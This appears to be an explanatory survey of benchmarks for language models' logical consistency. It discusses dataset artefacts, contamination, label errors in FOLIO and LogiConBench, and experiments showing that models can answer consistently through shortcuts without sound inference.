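| Unrelated text | 21.6% |
| Relevant text found by keyword search | 69.1% |
| A mixture of five kinds | 91.5% |

Larger models can learn the same shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, recognized 96.3% of the difficult items before extra training, partly because it overused the label. After training on placeholders, it recognized 1.1%. The evidence for larger models is limited to this one, and 54 items are too few to detect small differences.

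These cues could easily remain in a bundle, because reformulations usually reword the claim and leave the evidence unchanged. If the evidence is a placeholder, a model that has learned to recognize it will answer "not enough information" to the claim, its paraphrase and its negation. All three answers are correct and consistent, even though the model has only recognized the placeholder.

### Testing with part of the problem missing

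The classifier that saw only JustLogic's statements is a partial-input baseline. Researchers keep one part of each problem, delete the rest from the training and test sets, train a new model on what remains and measure its accuracy. If the model does much better than chance, the dataset contains clues that a model could use without the deleted text.

The best-known early examples come from 2018 work on natural language inference (NLI). In SNLI, a large NLI dataset, each item pairs a premise with a second sentence, called the hypothesis. Paid workers wrote the hypotheses and often used words like "no" and "nothing" when asked for a contradiction. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that a version of BERT trained only on the hypotheses got 70.1% of SNLI right, compared with 88.3% when given both sentences and about 33% for guessing.

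A low score doesn't prove that a dataset is clean, because the clue may be visible only when the parts are together. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of code words gives away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
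| Premise has C | Contradicted | Entailed | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradicted | Entailed |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis cannot use the code words to predict the label. A model that sees both can look up the label without understanding either sentence.

Real datasets contain weaker versions of this. When Feng and colleagues also gave their hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which eliminated about 15% of its errors. For example, the word "camera" helped it label "The young boy is crying" as contradicted, presumably because people in front of cameras are usually smiling.

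JustLogic's overlap clue is also visible only when a model compares the statement with the premises. But a baseline given the full input may still miss such a clue. When Chen and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on the premises and statement together, it scored 38.4%, compared with 63.2% on the statement alone. Word counts can't show whether a statement repeats one of the premises, and the added text probably obscured the clue in the statement's wording.

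### Do artefacts explain inconsistency under paraphrase?

If models rely on particular words, paraphrasing should remove some of those words and make the models less consistent. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether this explains the inconsistency they found on ParaNLU. They trained a RoBERTa model on the new sentence alone, such as the one about the gutter, and grouped the problems by whether that model answered the original version correctly. A correct answer suggests that the sentence contains an artefact. They then measured how consistent RoBERTa models that saw the whole problem were on each group.

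| Set of problems | Artefact likely | Artefact unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.4% | 84.0% |
| ATOMIC | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| Social norms | 90.9% | 93.5% |

Artefacts can't fully explain the models' inconsistency, because the models were also inconsistent on problems that probably had none. On two of the three datasets, the models were slightly more consistent on problems where an artefact was likely, possibly because some of the clues remained after paraphrasing.

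The division is rough because a partial-input model gets about half of a two-choice test right by chance, so many problems in the "likely" group may contain no artefact. It's also unclear how many clues the paraphrases removed. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that they removed most of them. After adjusting for how the problems were selected, the partial-input model's accuracy in the "likely" group fell from 100% on the originals to between 54% and 59% on the paraphrases. Without that adjustment, its accuracy on the paraphrases was 77% to 82%, so within the sample it usually gave the same answer after the rewording.

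### Answering from prior knowledge

A model can also look consistent without using the premises if it has already learned the answer. For example, a model that has learned that cats are mammals can correctly answer the original question, its paraphrase and its negation from that fact alone, so adding negated questions doesn't reveal the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues tested for this by asking GPT-4, a 2023 model, to answer benchmark questions with the premises removed. It got 52.1% right on LogiQA 2.0, a set of four-choice exam questions where chance is 25%. On FOLIO, which has three choices, it got 40.0%. The FOLIO questions include one about which country won the most medals at the last Summer Olympics. Llama-3-70B did about as well, with 48.3% on LogiQA 2.0 and 43.3% on FOLIO.

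Without the premises, GPT-4 scored 33.7% on JustLogic, almost exactly chance, but a simple classifier reached 63.2%. Asking GPT-4 tests whether general knowledge gives away the answers, while training a classifier tests whether the dataset has a pattern that a model could learn from its examples.

One remedy is to use premises that conflict with common knowledge. *ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2024) adapts a question about where someone first ends up after leaving the planet. In one version, the premises are that outer space is part of a watch and that the watch is near the planet, which support the usual answer, "outer space". Another version moves the word "not" so that the premises support the absurd answer "pay debts". A model that answers from memory will get only the first version right.

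Another remedy is to replace real names with invented ones. *MemoReason* (2026) did this in documents that models had to reason about. All nine tested models had a statistically significant drop in score when the replacement changed the correct answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. A bundle that keeps the real names and the real answer could therefore miss much of the effect of memory.

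### Memorized test items

The text used to train a model may include the benchmarks themselves, a problem known as contamination. A model that has memorized an answer may repeat it however the question is worded, and so look consistent. If it repeats the answer only for the published wording, it may fail the reworded versions and look inconsistent.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried to expose memorization by changing the details of math problems. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the grade-school problem set mentioned earlier, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did better on the original questions than on a typical set of new ones. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. They suggested contamination as one explanation and argued that the models were imitating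 reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. But for some models, including GPT-4o, accuracy barely dropped.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) later weakened the case. It repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. It also found that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers. After allowing for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight, so some of the failures may have been arithmetic mistakes. The paper found only two models for which patterns learned from training data were the sole remaining explanation.

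A change that isn't statistically significant could still be real, because a drop of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 original questions. The retested models are also old and small, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so we can't learn much from either study about the models of late 2026.

Paraphrasing avoids the problem of larger numbers. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two small open models were less accurate on paraphrased science questions than on the originals, possibly because they had memorized the originals. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases where a model failed the original and got a paraphrase right, which memorizing the original can't explain.

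Suppose a model gets only the original right on 80 questions and only the paraphrase right on 60. Judging by the 60 failures on originals, ordinary sensitivity to wording could account for about 60 of the 80 failures on paraphrases. Only the remaining 20 need another explanation, which could be memorization, chance or paraphrases that are harder to read. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares original and paraphrased versions of each item across models. According to its title, contamination affects models' scores more than their ranking.

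Comparing paraphrases can also miss contamination. According to *LogitTrace* (2025), the effects of contamination can persist after researchers reword or translate a question. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that training on paraphrases of test items can inflate scores, even though searches for matching text don't find those paraphrases. It also notes that a model may have memorized a question without relying on that memory to answer it.

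A model may recall a memorised answer even when a question is reworded. Changing the question so that the correct answer changes tests for this better than paraphrasing does. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) pairs paraphrases with versions of a question in which exactly one number is different. A model that relies on memory may keep giving the old answer. However, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out, a new number also changes the mathematical problem, so the new version may be harder.

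*ReverseMath* (2026) reverses a problem by hiding one of its numbers and supplying the original answer. For example, "Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more; how many does she have?" becomes "Ann has 3 apples, buys some more and now has 7; how many did she buy?" The numbers are no larger than before, but a model that repeats the memorized answer, 7, will be wrong. The reversed problem can still be harder, because it requires subtraction instead of addition.

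## When does the benchmark itself cause the recorded contradiction?

A consistency score can penalize a model for mistakes made by the people or programs that built the benchmark. Suppose the gold label for "Is Tom a mammal?" is "yes", but the label for "Does Tom belong to the mammals?" is mistakenly "no". A model that consistently answers "yes" to both questions then fails, while one that contradicts itself by answering "yes" and then "no" passes.

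Wrong labels are only one of the possible faults:

| Fault | Example | What the benchmark records |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | "Tom has a cat or a dog. He has a cat. Does he have a dog?" has the label "no" | An error, if the model answers "cannot be determined" |
| A rewrite that changes the meaning | "Is this animal necessarily a dog?" becomes "Is this animal necessarily not a dog?" | A failure to reverse the answer, if the model correctly says "no" to both |
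| Failed answer extraction | A response begins "No cat is a reptile" and concludes that Tom is a mammal | "No", if the program reads only the first word |
| Variation between runs | A model answers "yes" nine times in ten, whatever the wording | Disagreement between two versions 18% of the time |

The dog example is based on a real question. In CRTBench, Gu and Chen's reformulation benchmark, the "negated" version of "Is this animal necessarily a dog?" is "Can we rule out that this animal is a dog?" Both are correctly labeled "no", so the score is unaffected. But a program that required opposite answers would have recorded the correct answers as a contradiction.

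Label errors do more damage in bundles than in single questions. If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect model passes only 77% of five-question bundles (0.95 to the fifth power). If the builders instead derive the other four labels from the first, a wrong first label makes the perfect model fail all five questions, but this affects only 5% of bundles.

### Two readings of "or" and "all"

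"Or" is inclusive when it means "at least one" and exclusive when it means "exactly one". If Tom has a cat or a dog, and we know he has a cat, he might also have a dog under the inclusive reading but not under the exclusive one. Some benchmark questions prevent this confusion by stating which meaning applies. *Quizzing the Translation* (2026) quotes a premise from the logic benchmark FOLIO that ends "or loves animals, or both".

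How contradictory premises are handled can affect the results when a program does the reasoning. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that revises answers to logic problems using a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. The system changed 378 answers, and 52 of the changes were wrong. In 41 of these, the formal premises contradicted each other, so the prover could prove any statement. It tried each statement before its negation, so all 41 answers became "true". Another 28 changes rested on contradictory premises and were right only because the gold label was "true".

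One cause was the translation of "either ... or", which the benchmark ProverQA uses exclusively but the system translated inclusively in 17 of these cases. Reading "or" inclusively usually makes a statement weaker, and so less likely to contradict others, but it makes a rule stronger when the "or" is in the "if" part. For example, "If Tom has either a cat or a dog, he rents" then also applies when Tom has both. This may have caused some of the contradictions.

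"All" has a similar problem. In modern logic, "All the visitors are doctors" is true if there are no visitors, so it doesn't entail "Some visitors are doctors". Traditional logic assumes that there is at least one visitor, and so do most people in conversation. On that reading, even the contrapositive isn't quite equivalent to the original, because "Everyone who is not a doctor is not a visitor" assumes that some people are not doctors, and the original doesn't.

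### Why did GPT-5.4 stop answering?

This ambiguity might explain why GPT-5.4 did much worse on CRTBench's 50 families about quantifiers (words like "all" and "some") when it reasoned more. It got every version right in 92% of these families with no reasoning, but in only 20% at high reasoning effort. At high effort it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the gold labels. Gu and Chen inspected the outputs and attribute these answers to overcaution, saying the model treated valid inferences as undetermined.

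The other 131 answers were all correct. The model never said "yes" where the label was "no", or the reverse, so none of the 40 failed families contains a direct contradiction. The model abstained on 24 original questions, 38 double negations, 26 negations, 26 quantifier rewrites and only five contrapositives, so at most five families can consist entirely of abstentions. In the other 35 or more, the model was still inconsistent, giving a definite answer to one version and "cannot be determined" to another.

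Overcaution would produce this pattern, but so would labels that assume something exists when the question doesn't say so. If the benchmark asks whether some visitors are doctors, given only that all of them are, "cannot be determined" is the right answer in modern logic, because there may be no visitors. The paper prints none of its quantifier questions, and Gu and Chen promised to release the data only upon acceptance, so the cause is unknown. OpenAI's o4-mini, which also reasons before answering, failed only 11 of the benchmark's 350 families, so it must have passed at least 39 of the 50 quantifier families. This suggests that at least one reasoning model usually interpreted the questions as the benchmark does, though other interpretations may also be defensible.

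To help determine whether the wording or the model causes the abstentions, researchers could add a premise such as "There is at least one visitor" to each question. If the abstentions disappeared, the wording would be at fault.

The benchmark's main conclusion about reasoning effort depends on whether the quantifier families are included. Without them, high effort raises GPT-5.4's family score from 85.7% to 97.7% instead of leaving it unchanged.

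### Auditing FOLIO with theorem provers

FOLIO is easier to audit than most benchmarks because each problem is written in both English and logical formulas. A prover or solver can work out from the formulas whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. If the result differs from the gold label, the label or a formula is wrong, and a person has to find out which.

At least three teams have checked the validation set of just over 200 problems. *LINC* (2023) removed 22 problems, eight of them because the label didn't match the formulas. In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026) used the prover Vampire and language models that repaired faulty formulas. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two people trained in logic review every entry, then checked the corrected version with the solver Z3.

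| Audit | Suspected label errors | Method |
|---|---|---|
| *LINC* | 8 of 204 (3.9%) | Compare the label with the original formulas |
| Ni and colleagues | 1.5% of 203 | Repair the formulas automatically, then compare |
| Brunello and colleagues | 17 (8.4%) | Review by hand, then compare with corrected formulas |

The 1.5% figure is probably too low. Ni and colleagues' system kept repairing the formulas until the prover gave the expected label, so it could have changed a correct formula to match a wrong label. It also left 19.2% of the validation problems and 30.4% of the training problems unresolved.

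The original formulas were also unreliable. Brunello and colleagues found that 117 of the 275 formulas they reviewed (42.5%) were wrong; 29 had faulty syntax and 88 misrepresented the English sentence. The original formulas conflicted with the gold labels 18% of the time, about twice the share of labels that the reviewers changed. More than one translation was defensible for 17.8% of the sentences, including some whose formulas were wrong. In 9.1% of cases, the two reviewers initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct.

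*Beyond Correctness* gives an example of a mistranslated formula from the training set, which states that every professional with a high win ratio belongs to the "Big 3". The paper suggests that this error may have caused a wrong label, and lists six other problems with similar faults.

Correcting the data greatly changed some models' scores for translating sentences into logic. Google's Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and GPT-4o-mini from 48.4% to 61.5%. The models also received a corrected list of symbols to use, so the gains don't come from the answer key alone. These scores don't measure how much the errors affect question answering. On that task, 17 labels changed, so a model that gives the same answers as before can gain or lose at most 8.4 percentage points.

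A prover can guarantee that a problem's label is correct without guaranteeing that the problem needs all its premises. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) found that in 54% of ProverQA's hard problems, the reference reasoning cites unnecessary premises. If someone reformulated the problems by deleting a cited premise and changing the label to "uncertain", the new label would be wrong in many of them because the conclusion would still follow.

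### LogiConBench and its three tasks

Some benchmarks ask models to judge consistency directly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LogiConBench*, generate 280,000 problems by program. Their generator builds a graph in which each node is a logical formula and arrows mark which formulas imply which. It picks two to five formulas, works out which combinations of "true" and "false" are possible, and turns the formulas into English with templates and random words. The benchmark has three tasks:

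- **Judging.** The model receives some statements with a truth value for each, and decides whether they lead to a contradiction.
- **Listing.** The model lists every combination of truth values that is consistent. Five statements have 32 combinations to consider.
- **Writing.** The model receives basic facts with fixed truth values, divided into groups, and writes ten new statements for each group. A program translates the statements into logic and checks combinations with one statement from each group.

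The table gives results without worked examples, from the version of *LogiConBench* submitted for review. In the listing task, a model has to find exactly the combinations in the answer key.

| Model (2024–2025) | Judging five: consistent / contradictory | Listing: two / five statements | Writing: two / five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.4% / 96.6% | 38.3% / 7.3% | 82.6% / 38.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 74.9% / 96.9% | 7.2% / 0% | 83.6% / 42.7% |
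| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% / 95.3% | 7.7% / 0.9% | 80.2% / 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.1% / 93.8% | 4.3% / 0% | 77.6% / 17.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95.1% / 2.4% | 2.7% / 0% | 69.6% / 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.4% / 14.9% | 1.8% / 0% | 70.3% / 28.7% |

The best overall listing result was GPT-5's average of 34%, after three worked examples that included the reasoning.

Listing combinations is harder than the error rates for judging them one at a time would suggest. With two statements, GPT-5 misjudged 11.6% of consistent combinations and 8.3% of contradictory ones. If it had listed combinations by judging all four in turn at those error rates, it would have gotten at least 57% of the problems entirely right, even if no problem contained more than one error, but it got only 38.3% entirely right.

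Chen, Zhou and colleagues report that whether the statements agree with common knowledge makes little difference, which is true of GPT-5 but not of every model. With four statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for listing was 0.83 when the statements fit common knowledge and 0.03 when they conflicted with it.

None of these tasks tests whether a model's own answers are consistent with each other. The judging and listing questions are about someone else's statements and have right and wrong answers, so their scores measure accuracy. A model could spot every contradiction it was shown and still contradict itself. To test for this, researchers could check whether the model calls a combination contradictory in the judging task and then includes that combination in its list.

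The writing task comes closer, but its groups share no basic facts, so statements from different groups can't contradict each other unless one is contradictory by itself. The score depends on whether each statement agrees with the assigned truth values. It drops from two groups to five largely because more statements have to be right. If 84% of the statements in every group are right and errors are independent, about 71% of pairs will be entirely right but only 42% of sets of five.

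### Checking the labels with truth tables

The submitted version contains several logical errors, which the published version may have corrected. It describes the start of the graph as "p or q" implying p, and p implying "p and q". A truth table shows that neither implication is valid:

| p | q | Does "p or q" imply p? | Does p imply "p and q"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Holds | Holds |
| True | False | Holds | Fails |
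| False | True | Fails | Holds |
| False | False | Holds | Holds |

Both arrows should point the other way. In a worked example in the appendix they do, so this may be only a printing mistake.

That example has a different problem, though, because two of its eight labels are wrong. Its three statements are "p or not u", "p" and "s and not p". The submission lists "false, true, false" as possible, but if p is true then "p or not u" must be true. It also lists "true, false, false" as impossible, although it occurs when p, u and s are all false. A model that listed the five possible combinations correctly would score 0 on exact match and 0.8 on F1.

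The labeling method has a deeper weakness. Because it checks the arrows one at a time, it can accept impossible combinations of labels. Suppose the statements are "The shop is open or it is raining", "The shop is open" and "The shop is open or it is not raining". The second implies each of the others, so the graph has two arrows. The combination "true, false, true" satisfies both arrows, but it is impossible. If the shop is closed, the first statement is true only if it is raining, and the third only if it is not. "False, false, false" also satisfies both arrows and is impossible. When the arrows are correct, the method never rejects a possible combination.

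The results for GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast roughly match what such errors would produce. After worked examples with reasoning, both correctly rejected at least 99.8% of the contradictory five-statement lists but accepted only about 80% of those labeled consistent. Perhaps a fifth of the lists labeled consistent are actually contradictory, or perhaps both models reject consistent lists too often. Qwen3-235B accepted 99.4% of the lists labeled consistent, but it also accepted 41% of the contradictory ones. These scores don't show that wrong labels affected the results. The generator uses only eight basic statements, so a 256-row truth table would be enough to check each label.

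Some of the reported scores can't be right whatever the labels are:

- On "hard" judging problems, several accuracies are above 100%, including 108.86% for DeepSeek-R1. Every model's overall accuracy also rises by exactly 0.05 percentage points with each added statement, under all three kinds of prompt.
- Grok 4 Fast's 7.2% for listing with two statements appears beside an F1 score of zero, but an exactly correct list has an F1 score of 1. None of its answers were in the required format.

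GPT-4o's judging scores are suspicious too. On lists of two statements, it correctly judged 36.9% of the consistent lists and 29.0% of the contradictory ones. Random guessing would score about 50% on each, and always giving the same answer would score 100% on one of them, so many of its responses may have been unreadable or something other than "yes" or "no".

### Separating the model's errors from the benchmark's

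When a model fails a bundle, researchers can look for the cause in this order:

1. **Read the original response.** Confirm that the extracted answer is the one the model gave. Ni and colleagues' evaluation program records timeouts, program errors and unreadable answers separately, so they don't pass for reasoning errors.
2. **Ask the identical question again.** If repeats of one version disagree 6% of the time and two different versions disagree 8% of the time, the rewording explains only about two percentage points. Gu and Chen report no repeated runs, although random variation alone would hardly turn 92% into 20%.
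3. **Recompute the label.** Two people should translate the problem into logic without seeing the label or each other's work. A solver should first check that the premises are satisfiable, and then check the conclusion and its negation against all the premises together.
4. **Remove the ambiguity.** Add "or both", "but not both" or "there is at least one", and ask again. The new wording may need a new label.
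5. **Rescore the same responses.** Report results with the original labels, with the corrected labels, and without the disputed questions.

Checking every question by hand takes a long time. Brunello and colleagues had a language model pick out suspicious formulas for people to review first. They estimate that this would make 90% of the FOLIO formulas correct after people had reviewed fewer than 20% of them. People would have to review more than 76% to reach the same level if they went in random order.

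As with contradiction detectors, the review should also include a random sample of the questions that models pass, because correcting only the ones they fail can raise their scores but not lower them.

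## Can a model answer consistently without sound inference?

Yes. Even when every label is right and the questions contain no artefacts, a consistency score describes a set of answers, not how the model produced them. The argument has four premises:

1. Logical consistency is a property of a set of answers.
2. Sound inference is one process that can produce answers.
3. Different processes can produce the same set of answers.
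4. A score calculated only from the answers is the same for every process that produces them.

A consistency score, however high, therefore cannot establish that a model inferred its answers. Other evidence, such as the model's written steps, might help identify how it produced them.

### Three programs with the same answers

Suppose the premises are that every cat is a mammal, every mammal is an animal, and Tom is a cat. A test asks whether Tom is a mammal (yes), whether Tom is an animal (yes), whether it is false that Tom is an animal (no), and whether Tom is a musician (unknown). Three programs take the test:

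- A lookup program finds each question in a stored list of answers and never reads the premises.
- A word-matching program answers "unknown" if the question's last noun doesn't appear in the premises. Otherwise it answers "no" if the question contains the word "false" and "yes" if it doesn't. (The shortcut that beat most models on JustLogic works in much the same way.)
- A deriving program applies the premises until it proves the statement or its negation, and answers "unknown" if it can prove neither.

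All three give the same four correct answers, so they get the same score on every measure described so far. New problems separate them:

| New problem | Lookup | Word matching | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wug is a dax. Every dax is a fep. Tom is a wug. Is Tom a fep? | No stored answer | Yes | Yes |
| The original premises, but with "Tom is a pet" instead of "Tom is a cat". Is Tom a mammal? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

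The lookup program fails on invented words, but the word-matching program does not. Both fail when the premise changes, because the correct answer changes while the question stays the same. Each new problem rules out some shortcuts but never all of them. For example, a slightly better shortcut that also checks that the premises include "Tom is a cat" would get the second problem right.

Language models don't have to fit just one of these types. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, treat memorization as the extreme case of matching a problem to a familiar template. They tested models on puzzles about what people can work out from each other's knowledge. Changing a puzzle's story hurt performance less than earlier work had suggested, but the models consistently struggled when the people in a puzzle had different kinds of information and the familiar solution no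 longer applied.

### Is broad consistency still evidence of inference?

Consistent answers can be evidence of sound inference without proving it. A lookup table could pass any finite test with no inference, but few shortcuts will satisfy a large and varied set of constraints. If a model keeps satisfying them, inference becomes a more plausible explanation.

Passing a test is stronger evidence of inference when a shortcut would be less likely to pass it. Suppose that before the test we think a model is equally likely to be using inference or a shortcut, and that inference would pass 95% of the time. If a shortcut would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is using inference from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If a shortcut would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises it to only about 54%.

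So the reply has to assume that shortcuts would probably fail the test, which takes several things for granted:

- The answers are correct as well as consistent, which rules out a model that always answers "unknown".
- The constraints catch different shortcuts. A thousand more questions like the four about Tom would add almost nothing, since the word-matching program would pass them all.
- The model hasn't memorized the questions.
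- Training leads models to inference at least as readily as to a complicated shortcut.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. It failed in a well-known early experiment.

### What BERT learned from logic problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT on simple logic problems. Each problem consists of facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart, evil") and a statement such as "Alice is evil". BERT has to classify whether the facts and rules prove the statement, which takes up to six steps of reasoning.

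The researchers first proved that BERT was capable of this. They set its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one reasoning step, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps. Any failure after ordinary training would therefore not be due to a lack of capacity.

They then generated problems in two ways. The "rule-first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements they prove. The "label-first" method decides at random which statements will be true and then picks facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce problems from the whole range, but in different proportions. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems each way and trained one model on each set. The last four columns give accuracy by the number of reasoning steps:

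| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

These figures are accuracies, but they show what a consistency test would have missed. If the label-first model's errors were independent, it would get all five answers right in about 95% of five-question bundles on six-step problems of the kind it was trained on, but in only 16% on rule-first problems, even though the same rules of logic apply to both.

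The rule-first model used the number of rules as one clue. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so statements in problems with many rules are more often true. In rule-first problems with 80 rules, 92.7% of statements were true. When Zhang and colleagues mostly removed this clue from the training data, accuracy on six-step label-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

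This clue comes from logic itself, unlike the artefacts in JustLogic, so more careful dataset design wouldn't easily remove it. Many other clues exist, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules. Balancing the labels for just one combination of three such clues would have required generating at least 55 times as many problems. Training on both kinds of problem together didn't solve the difficulty either. The resulting model scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the same mixture, but 55.2% on problems from a slightly altered label-first method.

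Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The evidence for this is strong for long proofs but weaker for short ones, since the rule-first model scored over 99% on label-first problems of up to two steps. The model may have learned a procedure that works for short proofs and relied on clues for the rest.

BERT, a 2018 model, answers without writing out any steps. Later experiments suggest that whether a model learns a rule or relies on associations between tokens (the units of text a model reads) and roles in the rule depends on its training. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers controlled how closely particular tokens were tied to particular roles, then tested the models with those pairings reversed. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if the pairings had been perfectly reliable in training.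 Models trained on a larger vocabulary passed regardless of how reliable the pairings had been, presumably because learning the rule had become easier than learning all the pairings.

Longer proofs can also show whether a model has learned a general procedure or one that fits only familiar cases. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a small model that learned from rewards for correct final answers. It trained on problems needing at most four steps but generalized to problems needing up to 11. According to the paper's full title, this happens "only with the right data".

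A model that can represent the right rule may still not learn it. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare models that read their whole chain of thought with models that solve each subtask without seeing the rest. A model that sees everything can fit its training data by using irrelevant text from outside the current subtask. It could have learned the correct rule, but training favored this shortcut because it was simpler.

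### Changing the premises

Researchers usually can't inspect or repeat the training of a commercial model, but they can change a problem's premises and see whether the answer changes when it should. For example, they might first give the model the premises "Every cat is a mammal" and "Tom is a cat" and ask whether Tom is a mammal.

| Edit | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change a premise | "Every cat is a mammal" becomes "No cat is a mammal" | No |
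| Remove a needed premise | Delete "Tom is a cat" | Unknown |
| Add an irrelevant premise | Add "Tom is gray" | Yes |
| Add a contradictory premise | Add "Tom is not a mammal" | Depends on the benchmark's rules |
| Lengthen the proof | Replace the first premise with "Every cat is a feline" and "Every feline is a mammal" | Yes |

A good test includes some edits that change the correct answer and some that don't. Otherwise a model could pass by always changing its answer after an edit, or by never changing it.

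*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) reports a separate rate for each kind of failure. "Inertia" means keeping a correct answer after an edit has made it wrong, and "over-flip" means dropping a correct answer after an irrelevant edit. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had an inertia rate of 60% and an over-flip rate of zero. It always updated its answer correctly when a new premise supported the statement, but never when a supporting premise was removed or a new fact defeated the conclusion. The even smaller Qwen3-0.6B also had an over-flip rate of zero, but only because it answered "uncertain" after every edit. These rates are very rough because each model had only 20 or 30 test cases.

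In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) found the opposite failure in a larger experiment on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In their simplest task, three candidates have scores, and one also has priority. The model has to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. After the model answers, the researchers withdraw the priority and ask again. If candidate B had both the priority and the highest score, B is still the right choice.

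All the models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. The table also covers three older benchmarks. In the last two columns, the first figure is for direct answers and the second for answers after a short chain of thought.

| Task | Accuracy before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
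|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% / 74.5% | 93.1% / 91.8% |
| bAbI (following events in a story) | 76.1% | 64.5% / 79.8% | 56.4% / 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% / 53.5% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (applying rules to facts) | 52.7% | 28.6% / 41.2% | 42.3% / 58.4% |

A shortcut would explain the pattern in the first row. If a model treats the withdrawal as disqualifying B and picks the best of the others, it is right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay the same. Some written responses did this. These models would have scored 93% on a test containing only cases where the answer should change, and the problem would have gone unnoticed.

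Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised their direct accuracy on unchanged cases by only about three points on average. Park and colleagues got much larger gains by training models on the task, but these gains carried over only modestly to other tasks. We would expect this if the training mostly taught a procedure specific to each task.

Altered riddles test whether a model is recalling a familiar answer. In one old riddle, for example, a surgeon turns out to be a boy's mother, and an altered version might say outright that the surgeon is his father. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on real riddles and on versions with the trick removed. The models still looked for a trick in 49.7% of the altered versions, compared with 82.7% of the real riddles. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original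 right and the altered version wrong. A test using only the originals could not have revealed that memorization also hurt performance.

Answering "unknown" is one of several good responses when a needed premise is missing. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) contains 274 problems that each lack information needed for a unique answer. It ranks asking for the missing premise or giving a conditional answer, such as "if Tom is a cat, then he is a mammal", above a plain refusal. It counts silently inventing the premise as a hallucination.

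### Logic inertia

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, December 2025) gives the clearest case of consistent answers without sound inference. It uses "logic inertia" to mean that a model keeps drawing its usual conclusions after the premises have stopped supporting them.

One test has 100 groups of problems built from one template. In the main example, Anne is green or blue. Green people are cold, blue people are cold, cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. The model has to say whether Anne is cold, rough, young and nice, and it gets credit only if all its answers are right.

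| Change to the problem | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove a redundant rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Replace rules with their contrapositives | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Add double negations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Combine two to five such rewrites | 100% | 64.5% | 99.3% |
| Remove a needed rule | 29.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Add a contradictory fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |

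BERT would score as perfectly consistent on a benchmark made up of the original problems and the rewrites in the table. But when a needed rule was missing, BERT got the full set of answers right less than a third of the time. If it had been deriving its answers from the rules, removing the rule that young people are nice should have stopped it from concluding that Anne is nice.

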